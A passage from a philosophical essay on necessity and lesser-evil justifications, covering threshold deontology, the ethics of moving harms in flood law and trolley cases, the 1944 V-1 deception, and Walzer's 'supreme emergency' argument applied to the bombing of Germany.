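If *m* is 5, the surgeon must let five patients die but may kill one person to save six, which will still horrify most people. If *m* is 1,000, he may kill only to save more than a thousand. That seems more acceptable in the surgeon's case, but it also means that someone must let a thousand people die when he could have saved them by killing one.

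An agent who kills *k* people has to save more than *m* × *k*. Suppose that thirty people live on the farm and two thousand in the town. With *m* at 5, flooding the farm is permissible, because it saves far more than 150 people. With *m* at 1,000, the town would need more than 30,000 inhabitants. These figures assume that the flood is certain to save the town; if it had only a one-in-ten chance of working, then on the simplest treatment the town would need more than 1,500 inhabitants in the first case and 300,000 in the second.

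The same formula gives strange results when an agent can save the rest of humanity only by killing people who would otherwise have lived. With eight billion people alive and *m* at 5, he could kill up to about 1.3 billion of them. With *m* at 1,000, he could kill just under eight million, and if the rescue required nine million deaths, he would have to let the rest of humanity die. Someone who chose 1,000 with the surgeon in mind may well find this hard to believe. They could count future generations among the people saved, or admit that no single multiplier fits every case.

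A multiplier also differs from a fixed threshold. Suppose the duty not to kill no longer applies once more than a thousand lives are at stake, and the agent then minimises deaths. He could kill a thousand people to save 1,001, whereas under a multiplier of 1,000 he could kill only one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, threshold deontologists have not settled how an agent should reason past the threshold.

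### The charge that thresholds are arbitrary

Alexander thinks that no threshold deontologist can explain why the threshold should be a thousand rather than nine hundred or two thousand. He also argues that any threshold produces odd results just below it. Suppose that killing is permitted only when more than *m* lives are at stake, that *m* is 5, and that five people are trapped in a burning building. A rescuer who could save them only by killing a bystander may not do so. But if he pushes a sixth person into the building, he may then kill the bystander to save all six.

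One could reply that the rescuer may not count a danger he created himself. That rules out pushing a sixth person in, but not the case where a sixth person wanders in by mistake and thereby saves the other five. It is just as strange that, if six people are trapped and one finds his own way out, the rescuer may no longer save the other five.

Some defenders answer that the threshold is vague but that this is harmless, just as we can tell noon from midnight even though no particular minute separates day from night. Saving two people clearly doesn't justify killing one, and saving a million clearly does, but there may be no fact about exactly where the change occurs. This somewhat weakens Alexander's example, since nobody could identify a sixth person who makes the difference. But a rescuer could still turn a clearly unjustified killing into a clearly justified one by pushing in several thousand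 people.

A vague threshold is also more harmful outside philosophy, because a government that wants to act will tend to decide that enough lives are at stake, and nobody can prove it wrong. This is Lord Coleridge's worry about who should judge necessity, and it is a good reason to want an overwhelming case for acting.

Alexander's more basic complaint is that deontologists added thresholds only to escape embarrassing counterexamples. A book chapter written in reply, *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), argues that whether this is true depends on a deeper issue about deontology. It seems to matter, for instance, how a duty defeats the reasons against it. If the duty not to kill cancels every reason to save lives by killing, it is hard to see why those reasons would return when a thousand lives are at stake. But if the reasons still count and the duty only outweighs them, enough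 of them together will outweigh the duty. The threshold then follows from the theory, even if nobody can locate it precisely.

Another reply is that the threshold varies with the harm, so that it takes less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. The multiplier already works like this, since a larger harm to the victim requires a larger benefit to others. Defenders of this reply don't have to defend a single number of lives, but they still have to defend the value of *m*, and the case of the burning building still arises. Alexander and Moore's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article adds that a sliding threshold may give the same verdicts as a consequentialism that attaches extra weight to the agent's own wrongdoing. This need not trouble a deontologist much, because two theories can give the same verdict about what to do and still differ on whether the person harmed has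 a complaint.

Threshold deontologists therefore have to accept some odd results in cases near the threshold. That seems less bad than letting surgeons kill whenever doing so would save more lives than it takes, or letting a million people die to spare one.

### What belongs in the comparison

The multiplier does not account for who dies or why, which matters a great deal. David Rodin (2011), in *Justifying Harm*, compares a man who kills a villain to save the villain's victim with one who knocks over a bystander, bruising his ribs, while rushing to save an infant at the edge of a cliff. The villain is liable to be harmed and has no complaint. The infant's rescuer has only a lesser-evil justification, because the bystander is not liable, and he owes the bystander an apology or some compensation.

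Rodin argues that the same fourteen factors bear on both cases but combine differently in each. Eight concern the person who poses the threat, including how bad and likely the threatened harm is and how responsible he is for it. The other six concern the person who responds, including how much harm he does, whether he intends it, and how likely his response is to work.

An attacker is liable to be harmed only if he bears some responsibility for the threat. A lesser-evil justification doesn't require this, though harm to an innocent person counts as a greater evil than the same harm to a guilty one. Liability is also judged person by person, so if fifty guilty people attack together, their combined deaths are not a reason to spare them, whereas a lesser-evil justification must weigh the total. Rodin uses an example from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, in which 500 soldiers hold ten innocent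 people prisoner. He thinks that every soldier may be liable to be killed, but that killing all 500 would still be wrong because it would be the greater evil.

Effects on outsiders also matter differently for the villain and the bystander. The villain remains liable even if he is a surgeon on whom five patients depend. But if the bystander is the surgeon and his bruised ribs will stop him operating, the rescuer has to take the patients into account.

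Even in a lesser-evil comparison, some benefits do not count. Rodin imagines a surgeon who wants to get home by six and drives through town at 200 miles per hour. The surgeon reasons that if he kills a pedestrian, he can use the organs to save a patient, so the risk balances out. Rodin argues that the benefits of an unintended harm cannot offset that harm. If the driver were picking up his wife so she could perform an emergency operation, the life she would save could count, because saving it would be the purpose of the journey. By the same principle, a government that claims not to intend civilian deaths cannot defend them by saying they taught the enemy a lesson.

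Rodin also explains why people accept lesser-evil justifications much more readily for damaging property than for killing. Someone may burn one acre to stop a fire consuming five, but may not intentionally kill one person to save five. When the acre burns, its owner's right becomes a claim to compensation. A dead person cannot be compensated, so nothing remains of the right. This gives threshold deontologists a principled reason to set *m* higher for deaths than for acres, though it does not tell them how high. But the five people who die if the agent refuses to kill cannot be compensated either, so the reason works only if infringing someone's right is already worse than failing to save someone.

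Rodin argues by the same reasoning that armies have been too ready to accept unintended civilian deaths. He contrasts these deaths with those on a new road, which a planner can foresee in a general way. Drivers choose to use the road, benefit from it, and can vote on how safe it should be. Hardly any of this is true of civilians under bombardment, or of people whom a foreign state exposes to catastrophe.

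### The least harmful means

Even when an act would save far more people than it harms, the agent must use the least harmful of the effective means. In *Moral Liability to 'Crime-Preventing Neurointervention'* (2018), McMahan states this condition for defence against a wrongdoer. Harming him is unnecessary if an alternative would be at least as effective, less harmful to him, no more harmful to others and no more costly. In a lesser-evil case, the condition applies to harming innocent people.

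Often the safer option is also less effective. Thomas Hurka argues in *Proportionality and Necessity* (2008) that necessity is then a comparative version of proportionality. It requires comparing the net effect of each option, not just asking whether the harmful one does more good than harm.

Suppose an attack threatens a thousand people. An air strike would save all of them but kill fifty bystanders, while an evacuation would save 950 and kill nobody. With *m* at 5, the bystander deaths count as 250, so the strike passes the test of proportion when considered alone. But it would save only fifty more people than the evacuation, too few to justify those deaths, so it is unnecessary. If the evacuation would save only 600, the strike would save 400 more, which exceeds 250, and it could be justified.

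In a lesser-evil case, an agent cannot dismiss a safer option just because it is more expensive, although McMahan's mention of cost might suggest otherwise. His own example shows why. He imagines a convicted child molester who prefers prison to a cheaper and less harmful medical treatment that would protect children equally well. McMahan thinks it unfair to make taxpayers pay for that preference, because the offender is responsible for the danger and they are not. Innocent people who would be harmed in a lesser-evil case are not responsible for the emergency either, so the agent has no right to save himself money or trouble by harming them.

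If Feinberg's backpacker could have reached an open public hut by walking for another ten minutes, and would only have been cold and tired, she had no need to break the window. But if she would have lost her toes to frostbite, the hut was no longer a safe alternative. A drawback can rule out an alternative in this way when it is a serious harm, or when it uses up money that would have saved lives elsewhere. But a government that rejects a safer policy because it is slower, more expensive or politically embarrassing cannot say that it had no choice, so Premise 2 is false in that case.

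Someone other than the person under threat may be able to avert it more safely. In *Necessity and Other-Defence*, Eggert imagines a victim standing on a trapdoor above a crocodile swamp while a villain reaches for the lever. The victim can save himself by pushing the villain away, but this will knock over a bystander, and a crocodile will bite off two of her toes. That harm is proportionate to saving his life. But if a rescuer is able and willing to push the villain away without hurting the bystander, Eggert argues that the victim must leave it to the rescuer, because what matters is how much harm people suffer, whoever inflicts it.

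Eggert extends this to states. In one example, country A could stop an aggressor only by an intervention that would kill many innocent people, while country B could do so by diplomatic pressure. If A could persuade B to act, A's intervention may be unnecessary, even though A has no other effective option itself. A government therefore cannot establish necessity by considering only its own options. It may also have to try to get others to act, unless that would be unreasonably burdensome.

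This requirement has limits. A victim who cannot know that help will come may act on the evidence he has, even if a rescuer was about to step in. Eggert thinks that when the victim is unsure, how much extra risk he must accept depends on how serious the threat to him is and how badly he would harm others.

The condition also compares only different means to the same end, so someone can exploit it by describing the end narrowly. A government that aims to stop an invasion has to consider every method that would stop it, but it could exclude most of the safer ones by stating that its aim is to win a decisive victory by spring. The end has to be preventing the evil that supposedly justifies the act, since nothing else could outweigh the victims' rights.

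### Whether the victims may resist

The law generally forbids people to resist justified force, which is why the cabin's owner may not drive the backpacker out. It is far less clear that people must submit when the justified act will kill them. Rodin discusses a bomber pilot who fights for a just cause and whose raid will foreseeably kill innocent civilians. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that the raid is justified as the lesser evil.

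McMahan holds that the pilot's justification exempts him from liability to defensive force. It seems odd that someone could lose his right not to be attacked by doing what morality permits, or even requires. Rodin disagrees. Someone who overdraws his account to fulfill a moral duty to give to charity still owes the bank. Similarly, he argues, the civilians can say that the pilot's good reasons don't concern them, since he is infringing their rights. The benefits that justify the raid go to other people, and Rodin thinks such benefits generally don't affect liability.

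The analogy with debt is imperfect because the donor can repay the bank later without taking the money back from the charity, whereas civilians who shoot down the bomber prevent the good that justified the raid. Rodin allows for this by separating liability from permission. He says the pilot may be liable to be killed, but the civilians may still have to hold their fire because so much depends on the mission.

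His remarks on compensation make his side of the dispute more persuasive. He argues that people can sometimes reasonably be asked to give up defending themselves and seek redress afterwards, but not when redress is impossible. The cabin's owner can be repaid in the spring, but the civilians and the child tied to the front of the tank could not be compensated later. This would explain why the two cases seem so different.

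People whom another state exposes to a catastrophic risk have even less hope of redress. They may still have a right to resist the risk, even if the catastrophe is unlikely. Rodin would permit someone to kill an attacker who forces them to play Russian roulette, even with only one of ten chambers loaded. That attacker has no justification, so resisting him is easier to justify than resisting a government that really is choosing the lesser evil.

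Any resistance must itself be necessary and proportionate. The people at risk would not be justified in starting a war that would kill more people than the danger threatened to, but they might be entitled to sabotage an empty installation. A government with a lesser-evil justification therefore cannot assume that its neighbours must accept the danger, and it should count any fighting their resistance is likely to cause among the harms of going ahead.

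## Moving a harm onto someone else

Some people who plead necessity cannot offer a lesser-evil justification, because they do not reduce the harm. Suppose a farmer can save his wheat only by pumping floodwater off his field and onto his neighbour's. His neighbour then loses her wheat, so as much is ruined as if he had done nothing.

To move a harm is to escape it by making it fall on someone who would not otherwise have suffered it. Rabbis, judges, diplomats and philosophers have all objected to this and made rules about it, for somewhat different reasons. "Moving harms" is only a convenient label for what these rules address.

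### Floodwater

Rabbi Shneur Zalman of Liadi's code of Jewish law includes a rule about floods in the chapter *The Rules Governing Damage to Property*. If a torrent is about to wash away a man's field, he may build a dam before the water arrives, even if it will then wash away his neighbour's field instead. Once the water has entered his field, he may not drain it into his neighbour's. OU Torah's *Causing Damage* gives the same rule from a shorter code.

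Shneur Zalman reasons that the damage becomes the owner's burden when it reaches him, and nobody may rid himself of a burden by placing it on someone else. He applies this to soldiers as well as water. If townspeople have to lodge a king's army, a man may bribe the commander to spare his house, but only before the army enters the town. If the king demands money from two rich men by name, a courtier may not get them excused when others will certainly have to pay instead. But if the king demands it from any two men, the courtier may protect whomever he likes, even though two others will certainly pay in their place.

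So the edge of the field matters only because it marks when the harm becomes a particular person's. This idea is attractive, but it makes a great deal depend on timing, even though bribing the commander a day early leaves a neighbour with just as many soldiers as bribing him a day late. The rule also mainly protects property against people who want to save their own property. Shneur Zalman allows someone in danger of death to save himself by handing over another person's goods, if he intends to repay the owner as a court directs.

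English judges make nearly the same distinction. Deka Chambers' *Property Damage Briefing* (2017) traces their rule to an 1828 case in which commissioners at Pagham built barriers against the sea, and the waves then struck a neighbour's land with greater force. Lord Tenterden held that each landowner may build the defences he needs and leave others to protect themselves against "the common enemy".

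In *Whalley v Lancs and Yorks Railway Co* (1884), heavy rain had left water standing against a railway embankment, endangering it. The company cut trenches through the embankment, and the water poured onto Whalley's land on the lower side. A jury found that the trenches were reasonably necessary to protect the company's property and had not been dug carelessly. The company still had to pay, even though it had not brought the water there, because it had "transferred the misfortune from their land to that of the plaintiff".

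The company's trenches got rid of the water but also made it more destructive, so "transferred" is not quite the right word. If the company had done nothing, all the water might still have reached Whalley's land by seeping through the embankment, but it would not have done the same injury.

The claimants in *Arscott v The Coal Authority* (2004) lost, though they had suffered much more. When the River Taff overflowed near the Welsh village of Aberfan, some of the floodwater used to collect on the Coal Authority's land. A few nearby gardens got wet, but the houses stayed dry. The Authority then raised its land by about twelve feet with spoil from a disused mine, for recreational use. When the Taff next overflowed, it flooded 32 homes to a depth of a metre, and rescuers had to fetch many residents in the middle of the night. Deka Chambers reports that the trial judge and the Court of Appeal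 both dismissed their claims, and that Lord Justice Laws thought the defence applied even where the owner could foresee the damage. According to Building Law Monthly's *Nuisance, the Common Enemy Rule and Reasonable Foreseeability*, an owner may develop his land to keep floodwater out, but may not "export" water that has already come in.

Both results depended on how each party dealt with the water, and necessity had little to do with either. The railway company lost despite facing a real emergency, while the Coal Authority won even though its aim was a dry recreation ground.

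Judges have defended the line by appealing to reciprocity. In 1874 Baron Bramwell remarked that a man who puts up a barricade against a flood can ask a neighbour who complains, "Why did not you do the same?" If every owner may build a wall, each can protect himself against the water that his neighbours' walls turn away, but nobody is secure if owners may also pump water over the walls. Bramwell's question would have been a poor answer to the residents near Aberfan, who could hardly have raised their houses by twelve feet. A better answer is that they never had a right to use the Authority's land as a flood basin. The land had protected them for years only because its owner had not yet found another use for it.

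Bramwell's remark appears in the Madras High Court's *The Madras And Southern Mahratta ... vs The Maharaja Of Pithapuram And Ors* (1936), which applied the rule to more sympathetic facts. In July 1925 a flooded stream threatened a railway bridge. The company's inspector waited two hours, then cut open the bank to save the bridge and protect the travelling public. The water flooded the Maharaja's lands and damaged his tenants' holdings. The judges accepted that the inspector had acted in good faith and without negligence, but held that a good motive could not make a wrongful act lawful.

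Roman lawyers left conflicting opinions on whether a neighbour has a claim against someone who diverts water. One passage in the Digest, the Roman compilation of legal writings, gives him a claim whenever human work changes the water's natural flow. Taken literally, this would make even a wall wrongful if it changed the flow. Another passage denies him a claim against someone who diverts a torrent to protect his own land, on the reasoning that he is only keeping the water out.

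The Madras High Court only had to decide who should bear the loss. If a crowded train had been approaching the bridge, most people would surely have wanted the inspector to cut the bank and the company to pay for the crops afterwards, much as the shipowner in *Vincent* paid for the dock. So the case is better evidence that people must pay for the harm they move onto others than that they must never move it.

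### Hazards at sea

The United Nations (1982) adopted a stricter rule in its Convention on the Law of the Sea. Under Article 195, states that take measures against marine pollution must not transfer damage or hazards from one area to another, "directly or indirectly", or transform one type of pollution into another. So a government may not clean its harbour by dumping the contaminated mud off the next country's coast. It also may not burn toxic waste to keep it out of the water if the same poisons would still reach the sea through the air.

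A state can break this rule before anyone suffers damage because the rule also covers hazards. It covers indirect transfers too, so it seems to leave less room for defensive barriers than the flood cases do. A floating boom that keeps an oil slick off one beach and sends it towards another looks like an indirect transfer, though Lord Tenterden might have compared it to a sea wall. Article 198 also requires a state that learns of imminent damage at sea to immediately notify the other states likely to be affected. The warning gives a neighbour at least some chance to "do the same".

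Article 195 has no exception for transfers that greatly reduce total damage. Read literally, it would stop a government from replacing a deadly pollutant with a mild one, which its drafters can hardly have wanted. It also applies only to measures against marine pollution, so it cannot establish that every transfer of danger between states is wrong. But it shows that governments have accepted, in at least one field, that exchanging one hazard for another does not count as removing it.

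### Ducking, shielding and turning the trolley

"Ducking Harm" (1988), by Christopher Boorse and Roy Sorensen, raises a similar problem about people's bodies by comparing ducking a harm with using somebody else as a shield. Suppose a gunman fires at a man who has a stranger standing behind him. The man can duck, so that the bullet hits the stranger, or drag her in front of him. He lives and she dies either way, yet ducking seems permissible, or at least forgivable, and using her as a shield seems monstrous.

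An obvious explanation is that only the man who takes a shield needs the stranger, since ducking would have worked just as well without her there. The flood cases suggest another. The man's body protected her while he stood upright, but she had no right to that protection, just as the residents near Aberfan had no right to the Coal Authority's low ground. Ducking therefore withdraws something of his own, while dragging her in front of him takes something of hers.

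The ducker and the landowner each avoid a harm that then falls on one other person. Philosophers have written far more about an agent who has nothing to gain and can reduce the number of deaths. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) develops a case from Philippa Foot. A trolley with failed brakes is heading for five workmen, and a bystander can throw a switch to turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Thomson thinks the bystander may throw the switch, but that the surgeon may not kill his healthy patient for the organs.

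Thomson gives two conditions that the bystander meets. He saves the five by making what threatens them threaten one person instead, and the means he uses do not themselves infringe any of that person's rights. Turning the trolley meets the second condition because turning it onto an empty track would wrong nobody. Thomson calls this a "distributive exemption" because it lets people shift a harm that will happen anyway onto fewer victims.

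The surgeon does not meet the condition about the threat, because he would kill the healthy patient with a scalpel, not with the organ failure that threatens the five. Thomson gives the example of a hospital where the ceiling is about to fall on five patients. The staff could hold it up with a pump, but running the pump would release lethal fumes into a sixth patient's room. She thinks they may not use it. She thinks they may, however, deflect lethal fumes towards the sixth patient if the fumes are already drifting towards the five from the building next door. In both cases, acting would kill one patient and save five, but using the pump would create a new danger instead of redirecting an existing one.

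The condition about means explains why someone on a footbridge may not push a heavy man into the trolley's path. Pushing him would also make the trolley threaten one person instead of five, but shoving a man off a bridge infringes his rights even if he lands unhurt. Thomson doubts that the real difference between the cases is that the rescuer on the footbridge needs the heavy man's body, as the man under fire needs his shield. She imagines a side track that loops back to the main line, with a workman on it who is heavy enough to stop the trolley. Without him, the trolley would come round and hit the five from the other side. A bystander who turns the trolley onto the loop therefore needs the workman's body too, but Thomson still thinks turning it is permissible, since a short stretch of extra track can hardly matter so much.

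Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, points out that the same question arises about a flood or an unmanned missile that someone could redirect from a large city to a small country town. Like Thomson, she treats creating a new danger differently from redirecting an existing one. She thinks the driver may turn the trolley, but may not stop it with a bomb if a fragment would kill a bystander.

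Thomson admitted that she could not see clearly why there should be such an exemption. The usual thought is that the trolley will kill somebody whatever the bystander does, so he is only choosing where it goes. The workman on the side track can answer that the trolley was not going to kill him. Thomson had some sympathy with this answer, and suspected that the bystander wrongs the workman, though permissibly, because he makes the workman give up his life for somebody else's rescue.

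By 2008, as Kamm recounts, she had changed her mind and thought that a bystander may not turn the trolley onto the workman. She imagined a bystander who could also turn it onto himself. She argued that if he is unwilling to sacrifice himself to save the five, he may not sacrifice the workman, but he may let the five die. She then applied the same conclusion to a bystander who cannot turn the trolley onto himself.

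Nye (2014), in *On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants*, agrees with Thomson's conclusion but thinks her argument will not persuade opponents. Suppose one trolley is heading for five people, another for one man, and a third for a bystander who has a bazooka with two rounds. The bystander may surely save the five and himself, although this leaves the other man to die. Someone who thinks that turning a trolley is no worse than choosing whom to save can say that Thomson's bystander may also save the five and himself, although another man dies. But her argument is harder to dismiss when the agent stands to benefit. A government that sends abroad a danger it could bear itself deserves no credit for the rescue, because foreigners bear the danger instead.

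### Whether the distinctions survive

Nye argues that turning a trolley onto someone is no more permissible than cutting out his organs. In a survey he cites, 90% of respondents thought turning the trolley permissible, and 92% thought the transplant wrong. He tries to turn the trolley case into the transplant case through eleven changes, each of which he considers as morally irrelevant as the colour of the victim's skin. If he is right about every change, the two acts must be equally permissible or equally wrong. An opponent has to find a change that matters, or show that changes that don't matter individually can matter in combination.

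Some of Nye's examples are persuasive without the rest of the series. If saving five people could justify killing one as a side effect, a rescuer could drive over a child lying in the road if that were the only way to reach five drowning people in time. Few people would accept that. In another example, the bystander can deflect the trolley only by ramming a second one into it, after which both would roll downhill and crush a man asleep in his hammock. Nye thinks many people would now say that the bystander must not act, because this case makes it obvious that the man would have been fine if left alone.

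A defender of Thomson might answer that a rescuer who drives over the child makes his own car the threat, so the distributive exemption does not cover him. This reply works less well for the man in the hammock, because the first trolley, an existing threat, and a second trolley crush him together. It is unclear whether the bystander has moved a harm or created one, and it would be strange if the man's right not to be killed depended on the answer.

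Nye argues that either no strong rule forbids harming one person to save several, in which case the surgeon may operate, or the rule is much wider than people suppose and also forbids killing as a side effect. He leans toward the wider rule. He acknowledges that it would condemn much of modern warfare, and perhaps lead to something close to pacifism, because civilian deaths seem unavoidable. The wider rule would also make it harder to defend imposing a catastrophic risk on the grounds that the catastrophe is not intended.

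Graham (2023), in *Is Contrastive Consent Necessary for Secondary Permissibility?*, reaches a narrower conclusion by considering a rescuer who can stop a trolley either by turning it onto one man, which will kill him, or by hurling another man at it, which will paralyse him. Graham thinks the rescuer must hurl the second man, even though this uses his body. He concludes that harming someone as a means is not in itself worse than harming him as a side effect. But he does not infer that every way of moving a harm is permissible, since morality might allow some causal routes to a rescue and forbid others.

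*Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* also objects to such distinctions, arguing that they do not matter, in the right way, to the people who may suffer the harm. A family whose kitchen is under a metre of water will indeed not feel better on learning that their neighbour kept the water out of his own house rather than pumping it into theirs. But the family may also care what neighbours are *allowed* to do to them. They can plan for others building walls, but it is much harder to plan if anyone may pump floodwater into their house.

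Burri (2015), in *A Rights-Based Perspective on Permissible Harm*, offers a deeper version of this reply. She argues that rights against interference express the idea that each person should have the main say over what others do to her, and are not simply a way to reduce the number of injuries. On this view, the workman on the side track has a complaint even if turning the trolley saves four lives overall. This does not show that the difference between moving a harm and warding one off always matters as much as judges take it to. Nye's examples show that it is sometimes hard to tell which of the two someone has done.

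### Steering the flying bombs

The British government faced a real choice of this kind in the summer of 1944, when Germany began firing V-1 flying bombs at London. Burri reconstructs it from the official files. The Germans were probably aiming at Charing Cross, in the centre of the city, but most of the bombs fell short, and the average point of impact was in Dulwich, about four miles to the south-east. German engineers needed to know where the bombs were landing to correct their aim, so the Germans asked their spies in London, many of whom were by then working for the British.

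Sir Samuel Findlater Stewart, who chaired the committee in charge of home defence, proposed that these double agents report real explosions selectively, so that the bombs would seem to be overshooting. The Germans would then shorten the range, and the bombs would fall further out, where fewer people lived. Everyone expected this to save many lives overall, but it would also kill some people in the outer districts who would otherwise have survived.

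The War Cabinet discussed the plan on 28 July, with Churchill absent, and rejected it. Ministers thought it was not for the government to authorise action that would increase casualties in parts of south London, and that their position would be "indefensible" if the public found out. They told the deception officers to confuse the enemy instead. Sefton Delmer, who had worked for British intelligence, later wrote that Herbert Morrison, the Minister of Home Security, had asked what right ministers had to act as God.

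Findlater Stewart replied that trying to confuse the Germans was impracticable, because they would average whatever the agents told them. He suggested that the agents at least try to stop the bombs from moving north. On 15 August the War Cabinet, now with Churchill present, agreed. It allowed the agents to confirm the Germans' belief that they did not need to lengthen the range, and to strengthen that belief "within limits".

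The V-1s' average point of impact eventually lay in Beckenham, eight miles from Charing Cross and further out than Dulwich. Burri takes this to suggest that the deception officers carried out something like the original plan, though the files are inconclusive. By the end of March 1945, nearly 4,000 flying bombs and V-2 rockets had reached Greater London, killing almost 9,000 civilians. The officers took care not to consult ministers again. General Ismay wrote that the Chiefs of Staff had "got [their] fingers badly burnt" by involving them.

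Philosophers have usually described the case differently. Jonathan Glover presented a choice between letting the bombs fall on central London and diverting them to south London, which in his version they had not yet reached. He took Morrison to be defending the distinction between acting and standing aside. Burri objects that the bombs were already falling mainly on the south-east, and that nobody proposed standing aside. The government would have to give its agents detailed instructions whichever policy it chose. She also rejects the suggestion that the plan used the victims as a means. The agents needed real explosions to report, but they would report only those that had already happened, and the deception would not cause any explosions for that purpose.

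Burri herself attributes the ministers' reluctance to a government's duty to protect all its citizens equally, since the original plan favoured some over others. Keeping the bombs centred on Dulwich would have been easier to defend, because it could be expected to kill nobody who would have lived if the agents had fallen silent. Confusing the enemy would have favoured no district, but more people would probably have died. She concludes that steering the bombs outwards could have been part of the best response, provided that the government also credibly committed to ending the attacks quickly. People in Beckenham would then have borne a larger share of the danger for a time, as part of a defence that also protected them.

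The case for moving a harm is unlikely to be much stronger than it was here. The danger already existed, the Germans were to blame for it, and the plan would reduce the number of deaths. Even so, the ministers hesitated. They worked in Whitehall, close to the presumed target, and stood to gain from the plan. Their hesitation seems to their credit, even if Findlater Stewart was right.

### Four things one can do with a danger

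The flood, trolley and bomb cases involve four different acts, and someone who pleads necessity may easily describe one of them as another.

| Act | What the agent does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Warding off a harm | Keeps it from reaching him, without taking hold of it and passing it on | Building a dam before the water arrives; raising the land near Aberfan; ducking |
| Moving a harm | Makes an existing harm fall on someone who would not otherwise have suffered it | Cutting the stream's bank in Madras; turning the trolley; steering the V-1s outwards |
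| Enlarging a harm | Makes an existing harm worse, or makes it reach more people | Cutting the trenches in *Whalley*, so that seeping water became a flood |
| Creating a harm | Introduces a danger that did not exist before | Holding up the hospital ceiling with a pump that releases lethal fumes; stopping the trolley with a bomb |

One act can belong to more than one row. The barriers at Pagham warded off the sea and also made it strike harder next door. But each kind of act needs a different defence. Someone who wards off a harm can usually say that his neighbour had no right to use his land or body as a shield. Someone who moves a harm can't say this, so he has to point to the number of people he saves, as Thomson's bystander does. If he also makes the harm larger, he loses that argument too, unless he prevents something worse elsewhere. Someone who creates a harm can't say that it was going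 to fall on somebody anyway.

Reducing a danger to one group by placing a new risk on everyone creates a harm, or at least a chance of one. Suppose a government expects a deadly epidemic in a city of ten million people. It could release a contagious virus that makes people immune, which would reduce the chance of the epidemic killing everyone in the city from 10% to 4%. But the virus has a one in 100,000 chance of mutating and killing all eight billion people on Earth. On these invented figures, releasing the virus would prevent 600,000 expected deaths and cause 80,000.

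By releasing the virus, the government would create a new threat to people in other countries, not move the existing epidemic onto them. The virus is like the fumes from the hospital pump, on a much larger scale, so Thomson's exemption does not cover it. The government may say, as states in an arms race usually do, that it is only defending its citizens, but releasing a virus differs from building a dam, which adds no water to the flood. The government therefore needs a full lesser-evil justification, with whatever multiplier applies.

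It might reply that it is only spreading a danger, as engineers might spread a flood over a whole plain so that no farm gets more than an inch of water. But an inch of water is a small loss, whereas each person in the rest of the world would face a new one-in-100,000 chance of losing his whole life, to protect a city where he does not live.

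## The survival of a political community as a supreme emergency

The government that releases the virus is trying to save the people of one city. Many people think a government may go further when it would otherwise lose the whole country, including the institutions and customs its people hoped to pass on to their children. The German judges who ruled on hijacked airliners did not rule on that situation, and the International Court of Justice could not decide whether a state in such danger may use nuclear weapons.

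In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the American political philosopher Michael Walzer (1977) hesitantly concluded that leaders may deliberately kill innocent civilians in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he took from Churchill. Walzer otherwise forbids soldiers to attack civilians on purpose, so he is making an exception to a rule he believes in.

### The argument

In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin predicted that no treaty would prevent the bombing of cities, because a man with his back to the wall will use any weapon he has. Walzer objects that people do not always behave like this and often have a duty not to, as Lord Coleridge said of a ship's captain. A country that loses a war also usually survives. It may only lose a province or pay an indemnity, which would not justify killing the innocent, but an enemy may also murder millions of its people.

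Walzer therefore requires the danger to be both imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind". A distant threat of massacre does not meet the test, and neither does the certain loss of a province next week. His argument can be set out as follows:

1. An enemy threatens a political community with a horrifying disaster, such as the massacre or enslavement of its people.
2. The disaster is imminent.
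3. Only attacks on innocent civilians offer a reasonable chance of preventing it.
4. The loss of a political community is worse than the deaths of the same number of unconnected people.
5. Leaders may sacrifice themselves to keep a moral rule, but they may not sacrifice their people to keep it.
6. A loss this great overrides the civilians' right not to be attacked, without cancelling it.

Conclusion: the leaders should attack, although they wrong the people they kill.

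Premise 5 is weaker than it looks. Acting for others can oblige leaders to use every permissible means, but it doesn't make a means permissible. A lawyer, for example, may give away her own money but not her client's. Her duty to her client still doesn't allow her to rob a bank to keep the client solvent. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 4.

Walzer considers defending premise 4 by counting lives, since saving a nation usually saves more people than it kills. He rejects this because it would give large nations greater rights than small ones. Instead, he says that people can live in a world where individuals are sometimes murdered, but that a world where whole peoples are enslaved or massacred is unbearable. In *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, Primoratz (2011) recounts that Walzer later used Edmund Burke's idea of a partnership between the living,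 the dead and those not yet born in *Emergency Ethics* (1988), a lecture at the US Air Force Academy. Walzer thinks that the enemy threatens the community's "ongoingness", and that only the destruction of humanity would be a greater loss.

Suppose killers murder ten thousand people scattered across a large country, or all ten thousand inhabitants of an island with its own language. The number of deaths is the same, but in the second case nobody remains to speak the language or look after the graves. Most people would probably agree that the second case involves a further loss. It is much less obvious that this loss could justify killing someone who had no part in causing it.

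### The bombing of German cities

Walzer applies the argument to the British bombing of Germany. In June 1940 British crews still had orders to identify and aim at particular targets. In November, after the German raid on Coventry, their commanders told them to aim at the centre of a city. By early 1942 they were to aim at built-up areas, and expressly not at dockyards or aircraft factories. That year Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, proposed bombing working-class housing, which he thought could make a third of the German population homeless by 1943. The British bombing killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians, and seriously injured another 780,000.

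Churchill sometimes defended the raids as revenge that the public wanted. Walzer rejects this defence, citing a 1941 poll in which only 45% of people in central London wanted reprisals, compared with about three-quarters in some northern counties that had barely been bombed.

The military argument was stronger. British bombers could fly effectively only at night, and a 1941 study found that about two-thirds of those sent out attacked their target, and only a third of these dropped their bombs within five miles of the aiming point. So they could not reliably hit anything smaller than a fairly large city. France had fallen, German armies were advancing almost everywhere, and Bomber Command was the only force in the West that could strike Germany itself.

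Walzer thinks both conditions held from the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942. A Nazi victory would have been immeasurably evil, and it seemed close. By 1945, when Allied bombers burned Dresden, the Nazis were as murderous as ever, but they were losing. The Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war, so Britain had other ways to win and premise 2 was false. On Walzer's dating, most of the bombing has no defence. Cherwell made his proposal only in 1942, so the campaign became most systematic just as the emergency was ending.

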